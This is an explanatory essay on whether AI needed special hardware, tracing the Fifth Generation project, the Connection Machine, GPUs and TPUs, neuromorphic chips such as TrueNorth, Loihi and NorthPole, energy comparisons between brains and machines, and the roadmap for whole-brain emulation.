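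MITI planned three years of work on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on the full prototype, and later added a year. The stages cost about 8, 22 and 25 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

Engineers on the Fifth Generation project began with the logic language Prolog, which tries possible proofs one after another and so leaves little work for parallel processors. Ueda, a project researcher, designed a replacement called GHC, in which many rules can run at the same time. When several rules apply, a GHC program commits to one and never goes back to the others. This made parallel work practical but gave up Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives. The engineers built five models of parallel machine to run a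 language based on GHC. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, one had 512 processors and another had 256.

The machines were fast. In the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund, one of the project's foreign evaluators, put their speed at about 100 million inferences per second, which was at the bottom of the planned range. He called this a brilliant result, though he noted that the unit might have changed slightly since the target was set.

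McCarthy had expected this. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, a draft magazine article, McCarthy (1983) called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" that would very probably succeed. He was much less hopeful about making them intelligent, because he thought common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

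The 1992 evaluations support his view, and they came from people who liked the project. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, whose own logic language had influenced GHC, thought the engineers had reached their technical goals. But Shapiro (1992) conceded that the applications showed only that logic programming was practical, although its supporters had hoped to prove it superior beyond doubt. Some speakers at the evaluation workshop called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake, and most agreed that the software had had less influence because it ran only on the project's own machines. The researchers moved the software to ordinary Unix computers in a two-year follow-on project.

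### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a student at MIT, pointed out in *The Connection Machine* (1981) that programs that store knowledge as a network of linked facts become slower as they learn more, because they have more links to search. Programs with a few hundred facts already took minutes to make decisions they needed to make in seconds, and with a few million facts they would take years. Faster components would not be enough. Even in a supercomputer that fitted inside a six-inch cube, a signal would need a nanosecond to cross from corner to corner, and a machine with that cycle time would be less than a hundred times faster than those already on sale.

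His doctoral thesis, Hillis (1985), also called *The Connection Machine*, compared the computer with the brain. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at most a thousand times a second, for at most 10¹³ events per second. A large computer had about 10⁹ transistors that could each switch 10⁹ times a second, or 10¹⁸ events per second. By this count, the computer should have been 100,000 times more powerful, yet it could not describe a picture. Hillis blamed the standard design, in which one processor fetches items one by one from a separate memory. The processor is always busy, but it takes up only two or three per cent of the silicon, and the rest sits idle. Engineers call the narrow channel between processor and memory the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

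Hillis proposed to combine memory and processing in about a million small cells that would all work at once. In image processing, each cell would hold one point of the picture. To average every point with its neighbours, all the cells would pass their values left, right, up and down, so a million-point picture would need only four steps. For a network of facts, each cell would hold one concept. To find the shortest chain of links between two concepts, the machine would label the first cell 0, its neighbours 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until a label reached the second concept. The number of steps would depend on the length of the chain and hardly at all on the size of the network. Nobody could rewire the machine for each problem, so the cells would send each other addressed messages through a switching network.

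Of the three projects, this one came closest to claiming that exotic hardware was necessary. Hillis wrote that a thinking machine would have to process information "more rapidly than is ever likely to be possible with a conventional computer". His example was a Picasso painting of people and horses. A person can sum it up in a sentence, but the fastest computers would have taken many days. He admitted that speed was only part of the problem, because nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking.

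Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines Corporation in 1983, with early funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The first model, in 1986, had up to 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time. The company sold at least 70 machines across all models, including one to the US National Security Agency for $25 million. By 1991, its newest model combined specialized chips with ordinary workstation processors.

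Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. The usual explanation was that government science budgets fell after the Cold War, but Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, blamed managers for wasting a head start in a promising market. If Taubes is right, the bankruptcy is weak evidence against the design of the company's computer, the Connection Machine. The machine's style of programming survived. Its programs applied one operation to every item at once and then combined the results, and an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2024) compares this with MapReduce, the method Google used to process the web on large clusters of ordinary computers.

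### Why ordinary computers overtook them

The makers of special machines had too few customers to keep up. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. Chips were cheaper to design in the 1980s, but low sales still meant a higher development cost per machine. If development costs $50 million, a company that sells 7,000 machines has to recover about $7,000 on each, while one that sells ten million has to recover only $5 and can afford to bring out a better chip every couple of years.

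Hooker also reports that the performance of general-purpose processors rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or tenfold per decade on average. At that rate, a special machine that began ten times faster would have lost its lead in a decade unless its makers kept redesigning it. Tick (1992), a computer scientist who had worked inside the Japanese project, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that critics could accuse the project of naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which kept improving every year. He added that most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the project's main failure.

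Customers left because of price, but the machines never became intelligent because their programs depended on people writing down what the computer should know, and nobody had found a way to write down common sense. Faster inference did not solve that problem. Computers passed the Fifth Generation's speed target long ago, and no one has produced human-like conversation by running hand-written rules faster. Some researchers suspected at the time that people expected more than the science could deliver. Schank, Chandrasekaran and McDermott (1985) recorded a discussion in which Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, its American counterpart would collapse and every AI start-up would fail. The first and last of these were close to what happened.

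### Neural networks on video-game chips

The program that eventually worked was a neural network, which learns from examples and needs no hand-written rules. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the outputs are good. If W is a layer's table of weights, or matrix, and x is its list of inputs, unit i calculates the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j. Programmers feed in many examples together, so x becomes a matrix X and the layer's main calculation is the matrix product WX.

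This calculation suits a large number of simple processors. Suppose W and X each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product has a million entries, and each is the sum of 1,000 products. No entry depends on any other, so thousands of processors can work on different entries at the same time. Because the processors all follow the same instructions, they can share control circuits, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. The calculation takes a billion multiplications but has only two million input numbers, so each number is used a thousand times. If the chip keeps numbers near the processors while it reuses them, the channel to memory is much less of a bottleneck.

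Video games had already created a market for chips that do many calculations in parallel. To draw a scene, a computer does the same short calculation for millions of points, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many of these at once. Hooker cites researchers who tried neural networks on GPUs as early as 2004. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for other work. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng used GPUs to cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day (*Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*).

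The result that persuaded the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network now known as AlexNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a model sold to gamers for about $500. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they put half the network on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from their program's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The three wrote that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

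Also in 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. In 2013, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a network of about the same size on three machines fitted with graphics chips (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*).

Engineers had designed chips for neural networks before. Hooker mentions an analog chip from 1991 and another design from 1998, both promising but short-lived, because custom chips cost too much to revise and had no consumer market to pay for them. Large companies took up the idea again once neural networks had become profitable. Google started using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015. The first version had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next across the grid, so the chip uses each number many times before returning to memory. Nvidia added circuits for multiplying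 small matrices to its own chips in 2017. Google and Nvidia could count on a market because they designed their hardware for a calculation that was already useful to millions of people, whereas the builders of the 1980s had designed theirs for programs that they hoped would become intelligent.

### The hardware lottery

The engineers of the 1980s were right that massive parallelism mattered. Hillis's Connection Machine was especially close to the GPU, which also makes large groups of processors carry out the same instruction on different data. This design turned out to suit the training of neural networks. In 1992, Tärnlund had considered it a weakness, because he thought it made the Connection Machine a special machine for particular problems, whereas each processor in the Japanese machines could follow its own program.

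Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out at first and succeeded later. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors that handled one instruction at a time were badly unsuited to large networks. She writes that most of the specialised AI machines that engineers got working were geared towards logic programming instead. Large neural networks became practical only after people noticed that graphics chips made for games could run them well.

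Her account of the delay is persuasive, but data was missing as well as hardware. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs, and nobody had a collection like that in 1989. Some hardware of the period could also train neural networks. In 1987, Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used the Connection Machine to train one that learned to pronounce English text. The experiment was promising, but there were too little data and too few machines for it to grow into a field.

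Hooker thinks the available hardware still affects which research ideas succeed. Her example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because many of its steps are not large matrix multiplications. The history of language models also fits her argument. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most of them, processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, while many earlier networks processed them one at a time. Its inventors presented the shorter training time as a main advantage.

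Hooker also doubted that neural networks on this hardware could reach human-like intelligence. In 2020 she saw diminishing returns from adding parameters and feared that this route would cost too much, like trying to build "a ladder to the moon". Those doubts look much weaker now that companies have paid for far more training computation and the same family of methods, on the same family of chips, has produced the mathematical results of 2026. These results don't refute her lottery argument, which concerns ideas that nobody has been able to try at scale. Some neglected design might have reached the same abilities sooner or with less power, though, as she acknowledges, it is very hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

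### Are today's AI chips special hardware?

Whether modern data centres show that AI needed special hardware depends on what counts as special.

| Machine | Many processors at once | Designed for AI | Made in large numbers | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machine | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fifth Generation parallel machine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Connection Machine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
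| Graphics card of 2012 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google's TPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TPUs and Nvidia's current data-centre chips count as special hardware if "special" means designed for AI, but the cards that trained AlexNet count only if it means highly parallel, a definition that covers all of these chips. Neither definition helps someone who thinks digital computing itself is the obstacle. Every machine in the table is digital, so a laptop with enough memory could do the same calculations more slowly. Arguments such as Penrose's rule out general AI on all of these machines equally, and a success on any of them counts against those arguments.

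Hillis used "conventional computer" more narrowly, to mean one processor working through a separate memory. A GPU is unconventional by that definition, and he was largely right, since nobody could have trained today's models on a single such processor in any reasonable time. His example of describing a painting in a sentence has held up less well. A small model trained on GPUs can do this on a laptop's ordinary processor, although that processor now has several cores and does some of its arithmetic in parallel.

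Engineers have only partly followed his other recommendation, to put memory and processing together. GPUs and TPUs have some memory beside their arithmetic circuits, but most of a large model's weights sit in separate memory chips. Moving the weights between the two takes much of the time and energy AI uses. Engineers who wanted to avoid these transfers often based their designs on the brain, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and takes part in the computation.

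## Chips built like neurons

A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and the synapses connecting them. It keeps each connection's weight in a small memory beside the circuit that uses it. Its neurons usually communicate by sending brief pulses, called spikes, whenever they have something to send, while the circuits in an ordinary processor pass numbers along in step with a clock that ticks billions of times a second.

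A spiking neuron keeps a running total. Each incoming spike adds the weight of its connection, and the total slowly leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the total resets. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three inputs have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If all three spike close together, the total reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If the third spike comes much later, most of the total has leaked away and the neuron does not fire.

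Using spikes saves energy in two ways. A spike is either present or absent, so the neuron only has to add weights, not multiply, as the University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture* points out. A neuron that receives no spikes also does almost no work, though this saving depends on the task. A camera watching an empty corridor produces fewer spikes than one watching a busy street because it records fewer changes.

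### Carver Mead's energy argument

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, made the founding case for these chips in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). A microprocessor of the time performed about 10 million operations a second on one watt, so each operation used 10⁻⁷ joules. Mead estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, counting one each time a pulse reaches a synapse. Since the brain runs on a few watts, each operation would use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a billionth as much. He expected digital chips to improve by another factor of 100 before transistors became too small to work. Even then, a digital machine running at the brain's rate would need 10 megawatts.

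Switching a single transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. Mead attributed a factor of 100 of this difference to wiring, because most of the charge went into the wires. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from digital logic, which typically switched about 10,000 transistors for one operation. Engineers could reduce the first loss by keeping data close to where the chip used it. They could avoid the second only by giving up digital logic and letting the physics of the circuit do the calculation. For example, an analog circuit can add two numbers by joining two wires, because the currents combine.

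Mead's group used this principle to build a silicon retina. Each point on the chip measured the light falling on it and subtracted a weighted average of the light nearby, which brings out edges. Mead estimated that such chips used 10,000 times less power than comparable digital ones. But analog circuits are sensitive to small differences between transistors, so an early version of the retina produced a random pattern under even light, and the group had to add a way to correct each point.

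Mead's claim was about efficiency. He saw no "magic" in the nervous system and thought electronics could do everything it does, once people understood how. When IEEE Spectrum asked him in 2017 about machines with human-level intelligence, he replied that people had predicted the end of society with every advance in technology, and that it had never come. He did not use the energy gap to dismiss worries about AI.

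### SyNAPSE and the memristor

DARPA made a stronger claim in 2008, when it started a programme called SyNAPSE to build brain-like electronics. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's team, posted part of the call for proposals in *SyNAPSE* (2008). In it, DARPA said that the real world demands an intelligence that has "not yet been captured in an algorithmic-computational paradigm", and that programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient there than biological systems. DARPA blamed both the hardware and the need for people to write the algorithms. HRL Laboratories, another contractor, announced that limits of hardware and architecture "prohibit" computers from functioning independently in the real world, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008).

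The complaint about hand-written algorithms was fair for most software in 2008, but it was a poor argument for new hardware. Methods for learning from examples are also algorithms, and ordinary chips can run them, as they did for AlexNet in 2012.

Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler of Boston University made the boldest version of the claim while writing software called MoNETA for a SyNAPSE chip that HP was developing. In *The Brain of a New Machine* (2010), they wrote that researchers had long suspected that "real artificial intelligence can't be done on traditional hardware". They thought the missing part was the memristor, a component HP had built in 2008.

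A memristor is a resistor whose resistance can be changed by a voltage and then stays the same when the power goes off. It consists of a thin layer of oxide where two wires cross, and the voltage changes the resistance by moving charged oxygen through the layer. The device can therefore both store a weight and apply it. If a memristor has conductance G (the inverse of resistance) and an input voltage V, Ohm's law makes the current GV, which is the input multiplied by the weight. Several memristors feeding one wire give a total current of G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …. This is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network has to calculate, and the circuit produces it without fetching anything from memory.

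Versace and Chandler expected the new hardware to use a hundred to a thousand times less power than Nvidia's Fermi graphics chips. They admitted that a true AI "could hypothetically run on conventional hardware", but said it would be "fantastically" inefficient and need a huge cluster of graphics chips that used as much power as a Midwestern college town. They had started the article by claiming that AI needed new hardware, but by the middle they were claiming only that new hardware would be more efficient. Their college town comparison was a reasonable guess at the power needed to train today's largest models, which companies have been willing to pay for.

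The article also predicted that powerful brain-like systems would run on cheap, widely available hardware within five years. Near the end of that period, Physics Today's *Neural network chip uses memristors* (2015) reported that researchers had only just found a way to make suitable memristors compatible with silicon chips. Until then, nobody had made a neural-network chip from memristors alone, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Better Way to Build Brain-Inspired Chips*. The graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 were Fermi cards, which the article had used as its example of waste.

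Versace and Chandler said they would judge success by intelligent behaviour, not consciousness. Their first test was the Morris water maze, in which a rat uses landmarks to find a platform hidden under water. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind trained a simulated agent to find a hidden goal in a virtual version of this maze, using conventional hardware and far more practice than a rat needs. Versace and Chandler's broader aim was an intelligence that could cope with new environments without constant retraining. Models on digital chips can now do some of this, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show, but unlike a rat, they do not keep learning throughout their use. A graphics chip can update a model's weights at any time, but researchers lack a dependable way to add new knowledge without damaging the old.

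### TrueNorth

IBM completed its SyNAPSE chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It had a million neurons and 256 million synapses in 4,096 small cores, each combining memory and computation, and it ran on about 70 milliwatts. Samsung made the chip on a standard production line from 5.4 billion ordinary digital transistors, with no memristors.

Modha (2014) announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that the team had met DARPA's target of a million neurons. Versace and Chandler had listed the programme's goals per square centimetre, alongside figures for the human cortex. The table below gives TrueNorth's densities, calculated from the chip's totals and Modha's figure of 20 milliwatts per square centimetre.

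| Per square centimetre | Human cortex | SyNAPSE goal | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 1 million | about 300,000 |
| Synapses | 10 billion | 10 billion | about 70 million |
| Power | 2 milliwatts | 100 milliwatts | 20 milliwatts |

TrueNorth beat the power goal by a factor of five but had less than a hundredth of the synapses required. It also could not learn, so engineers trained a network elsewhere and loaded the weights onto the chip. Modha acknowledged that "we have not built the brain, or any brain," and described learning on the chip as something for a later generation. In its call, DARPA had praised brains for learning automatically from their surroundings, so TrueNorth lacked the ability that was supposed to set neuromorphic machines apart.

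IBM's team showed the chip picking out people and vehicles in video. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) reported a hundredfold energy saving on pattern-recognition tests. Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* (2014) put the saving at a thousandfold or more, but warned that direct comparison was difficult. DARPA recommended the technology for drones, robots and remote sensors with limited electrical power. The 2008 call had sought a new path to intelligent machines. By 2014 the stated benefit was longer battery life, although Modha still hoped for "a completely different way of thinking about computing".

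Modha also compared supercomputers with the brain. A simulation with 100 trillion synapses had needed 96 racks of a supercomputer and still ran 1,500 times slower than real time. He calculated that such a computer would need 12 gigawatts to keep up with a brain, which uses 20 watts. But that figure is for imitating a brain synapse by synapse, and intelligence would require as much power only if there were no other way to achieve it.

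IBM planned to put 4,096 of the chips in one rack, with 4 billion neurons in all. According to Modha (2019), the largest system it had built by 2019 used 64 chips.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, told journalists in an email that the TrueNorth chip seemed very limited and that its performance was "not what it seems". He criticized IBM's tests as inadequate and doubted that the approach would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors. The blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015) reports that, in a talk at MIT a year later, he pointed out that spiking chips had not beaten any of the field's standard benchmarks.

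Poor benchmark results are weak evidence against a young idea. LeCun's own neural networks spent years out of favour before suitable hardware arrived. But he also had a reason to expect spiking chips to disappoint: in *L'apprentissage Profond*, his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) argued that engineers should take inspiration from the brain but not copy it. His example was Clément Ader, who modelled an aircraft on a bat. It left the ground in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew, but did not lead to a practical aircraft. An engineer who copies an animal without knowing which features matter will copy the wrong ones too. Neuroscientists still do not know whether spikes are essential to thought or just the way cells send signals over a distance.

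By 2017 many neuromorphic engineers were trying to run deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on less power instead of offering an alternative to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* described the early chips as "something of a solution looking for a problem", and deep learning as the problem they had since found. Steve Furber, whose SpiNNaker machine was part of the Human Brain Project, said that nobody had yet shown a high-volume use in which neuromorphic chips beat the alternatives. He was 80 per cent confident that low-power versions for mobile phones would arrive within five years. Phones did get circuits designed for neural networks, but they were conventional digital circuits.

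Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, disputed even the energy saving. He said that TrueNorth's demonstrations used an early, less accurate form of deep learning, and that the advantage vanished once accuracy was taken into account. Dally had an obvious commercial interest, but his point was fair, because a comparison of energy use is misleading if one chip gives less accurate answers. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, thought the benefits might go beyond efficiency, and that brain-like chips might some day produce more sophisticated AI than deep learning ever could.

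### Why spikes are hard to train

The accuracy problem comes mostly from training. Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation. The program runs an example through the network, measures the error E in the output, and works out how E would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Take a unit whose output is f(z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. For the weight w on an input x, the calculation is:

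∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂f × f′(z) × x

The middle term, f′(z), is the slope of the unit's response, which is how much its output changes when z changes a little. In an ordinary network the response is smooth enough for this slope to be useful. A spiking neuron produces no spike below the threshold and one spike above it, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Suppose the threshold is 1, the running total is 0.8, and the neuron should have fired. Raising a weight slightly brings the total to 0.81, but the neuron still does not fire. The error stays the same, so the program cannot use it to detect that the change was in the right direction.

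Spikes are also an inefficient way to send precise numbers. A digital chip can send any whole number from 0 to 255 with eight bits. A neuron that represents the number by counting spikes may need 255 of them, and each spike uses energy. Using fewer spikes saves power but loses precision, which is one way Dally's trade-off between energy and accuracy can arise. TrueNorth added to the problem by limiting each neuron to 256 inputs and four different weights, to keep the chip small and simple.

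Researchers have found several ways around the missing slope. One is to train the probability that a neuron will spike, which can rise smoothly from 0 to 1, unlike the spike itself. Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016), in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained a network on a softened version of the neuron's response and then substituted spiking neurons. Their networks set records for that type of spiking neuron on five test datasets, including ImageNet. In a third method, now very common, the neuron spikes when the network runs, but the program calculates the slopes as if the response were smooth.

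These methods now work for large models. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, two language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that can convert their internal signals into spikes. The researchers adapted an existing conventional model and did the training on graphics chips, not neuromorphic ones. This supports the efficiency claim, since a spiking chip might one day run such a model using less energy. But it is evidence against the idea that intelligence depends on spiking hardware, because the models' abilities came from ordinary training on ordinary hardware.

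### Hala Point and NorthPole

Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, was then the largest neuromorphic system. It fits 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel (2024) presented it as a step towards "more sustainable AI" rather than towards a mind. Zhejiang University followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts.

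Intel's main result was that Hala Point could run conventional deep networks at up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt, which it said rivalled or exceeded graphics chips. The test conditions weaken that comparison, because Intel fed random noise into a network from which it had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the neurons were active at a time. The reported speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second is also about fifty times the capacity Intel gives for the system, 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. Presumably the larger number counts all the operations a full network would have needed, including those Hala Point could skip. Skipping them is an advantage only if the thinned network still gives good answers, which a test on random noise can't show.

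The evidence is better for small jobs. Intel reported that Loihi systems had used up to 100 times less energy than ordinary processors and graphics chips on some AI and optimization problems, while running up to 50 times as fast. They suit live video or sound because they don't need to group inputs into batches, as graphics chips often do for efficiency. Intel hopes that future versions will let language models learn continuously from new data, but it has not demonstrated this on Hala Point.

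IBM's NorthPole chip, published in 2023, keeps memory beside computation as TrueNorth did, but calculates with ordinary low-precision numbers instead of spikes. "We are driven not so much by neuroscience," Modha said of it in 2025. NorthPole classified images five times faster than a conventional system and used a small fraction of the energy. In November 2025 Modha's team described a system of 288 NorthPole cards running language models on 30 kilowatts.

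That system also shows how far digital chips have passed the limit Mead predicted for them. At its peak it performs 115 quadrillion operations a second, using about 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each. Mead had expected digital chips to stop improving at around 10⁻⁹ joules per operation, several thousand times more. Stanford University's *Programmable Neural Silicon*, from a laboratory that builds neuromorphic chips, credits him with correctly predicting a ten-million-fold gap between computers and brains. But the laboratory was counting whole computer instructions, and chips designed for neural networks do much more arithmetic per joule. They perform simple 4-bit operations, and a synapse may do more than that each time a pulse arrives, but it would have to do far more for Mead's forecast to hold.

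Engineers have mainly achieved one of Mead's two savings, the one from keeping data close to the computation. TrueNorth, Loihi 2 and NorthPole are all digital, so none of them can achieve the factor of 10,000 that he expected from analog physics. That larger saving, which later drew Geoffrey Hinton to analog hardware, is still possible in principle, so the efficiency claim remains open.

### A brain's working day

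A human brain gets less done on its 20 watts than people tend to assume. Over an eight-hour working day, it uses 160 watt-hours, or 576,000 joules. If its owner typed 40 words a minute all day without a pause, they would produce 19,200 words. That is about 25,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), at three-quarters of a word per token.

IBM's NorthPole system can run three copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters for 28 users at once, giving each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users, the system produces 30,000 tokens a second and uses about 1 joule per token. If 28 is the total for all three copies, it uses 3 joules per token. Producing the typist's output would therefore take between 26,000 and 77,000 joules, or 1/22 to 1/7 of the energy the brain used.

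The comparison favours the machine in some respects. A small model writes worse than a good professional, and it would lose its advantage if it had to produce 7 to 22 tokens of reasoning and rough drafts for every token it delivered. The best models often reason at greater length than that and use more energy per token. The calculation also leaves out training, which takes a vast amount of electricity but serves every later user of the model. In other respects the comparison favours the brain, because hardly anyone can write for eight hours without stopping, and the body uses several times as much power as the brain. Google's own estimate for its larger models also suggests an advantage for the machine. In 2025 it estimated that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, so the 160 watt-hours a brain uses in an eight-hour day would power about 670 answers, or one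 every 43 seconds.

Counting neurons gives the opposite result. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) calculated that matching the brain's neuron count with Hala Point hardware would take 226 kilowatts, about 11,000 times as much power as the brain uses. Both calculations are right. A machine that has to reproduce the brain's parts uses far more energy than the brain, but one that only has to produce a page of text may already use less. The brain is still clearly better at work that combines seeing, moving and learning on very little power, so a battery-powered robot has much more to gain from neuromorphic chips than a data centre does.

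## Copying a whole brain

Engineers who build brain-like chips copy a few features of the brain and hope they have picked the right ones. Whole-brain emulation is meant to avoid that choice by copying one particular brain. The copy could run on ordinary computers, so it does not strictly need exotic hardware, but emulation belongs with the other cases because it also ties intelligence to the brain's own machinery. Some people thought only a faithful copy would work, and others thought a copy would be ready before anyone designed an AI.

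Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, observed that after researchers failed to write down the mind's procedures, some turned back to the brain, believing they could at least copy it onto a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, saw an advantage in emulation because it seemed to have a well-defined goal, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

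### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result.

For the scan, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. The workshop participants agreed that the slices should be no thicker than that, and that the images should show details as small as 5 nanometres.

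Software then lines up the images, follows each fibre from slice to slice, marks the synapses and identifies the type of each cell. It also has to estimate how strongly each synapse acts on the next cell, which is harder because an electron microscope shows shapes but very little chemistry.

A computer simulates the brain using the method Turing described for imitating other machines. It stores the state of every part and updates it thousands of times for each second of brain activity. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to take a small fraction of the computing.

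People could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as a technician can copy a program without reading it. Emulation would take more knowledge than copying a program, because someone has to know how cells and synapses behave, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would take little insight into what these parts achieve together. They also set aside whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the donor.

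### How much detail a copy needs

Any copy of a brain has to leave out some details, so copying works only if those details don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. A computer chip meets it because small electrical disturbances don't flip its bits, so a program can imitate the chip by tracking the bits and ignoring individual electrons. Turbulent water does not, because its smallest eddies affect its largest ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked scale separation.

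"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be simulated, from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions. For most levels it estimates the computing needed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. At level 5, for example, the model divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations to update and needs 10,000 updates a second, so the total is 10²² FLOP per second.

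They then projected when a computer that fast would be available. For the slower trend, they assumed that mass-market computers would give ten times as much computing per dollar every 6.4 years, and for the faster one, they assumed that supercomputers would improve tenfold every 3.7 years.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
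| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ions in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | The same, plus small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | The same, plus proteins and their states | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The choice of level affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. Most people at the workshop thought the right level was between 4 and 6, but across that range the computing required varies by a factor of ten million and the date runs from 2019 to 2087. Anyone who dates AI from the brain's processing rate faces the same problem. Errors in the arithmetic hardly matter by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom's own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, but a factor of ten moves the date by only four to six years.

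*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the electrophysiology of neurons, its level 5, is detailed enough. On the slower trend in computing costs, a $1 million computer could run such an emulation in 2068. The paper calculated that a project spending $1 billion could do so 19 years earlier, in 2049, just before mid-century.

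The forecast for supercomputers has held up fairly well. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled these dates, like the others, as being for a $1 million computer, but they counted forward from the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. If we treat the dates as a forecast for the world's fastest computer, the faster trend predicted 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2019. The American supercomputer Frontier officially passed that speed in 2022, three years later than predicted.

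### Schulman's objection in principle

Schulman doubted that a mind could be separated from its brain. Engineers design computers in layers, and each layer depends only on what the layer below does, not on how it does it. A web browser therefore works the same way on very different processors. Nobody designed the brain, and Schulman argued that its levels are tangled together. Chemical imbalances in neurons can cause mental disorders, and changes in the mind also change the brain. There might be no level below which someone copying a brain could safely ignore the details.

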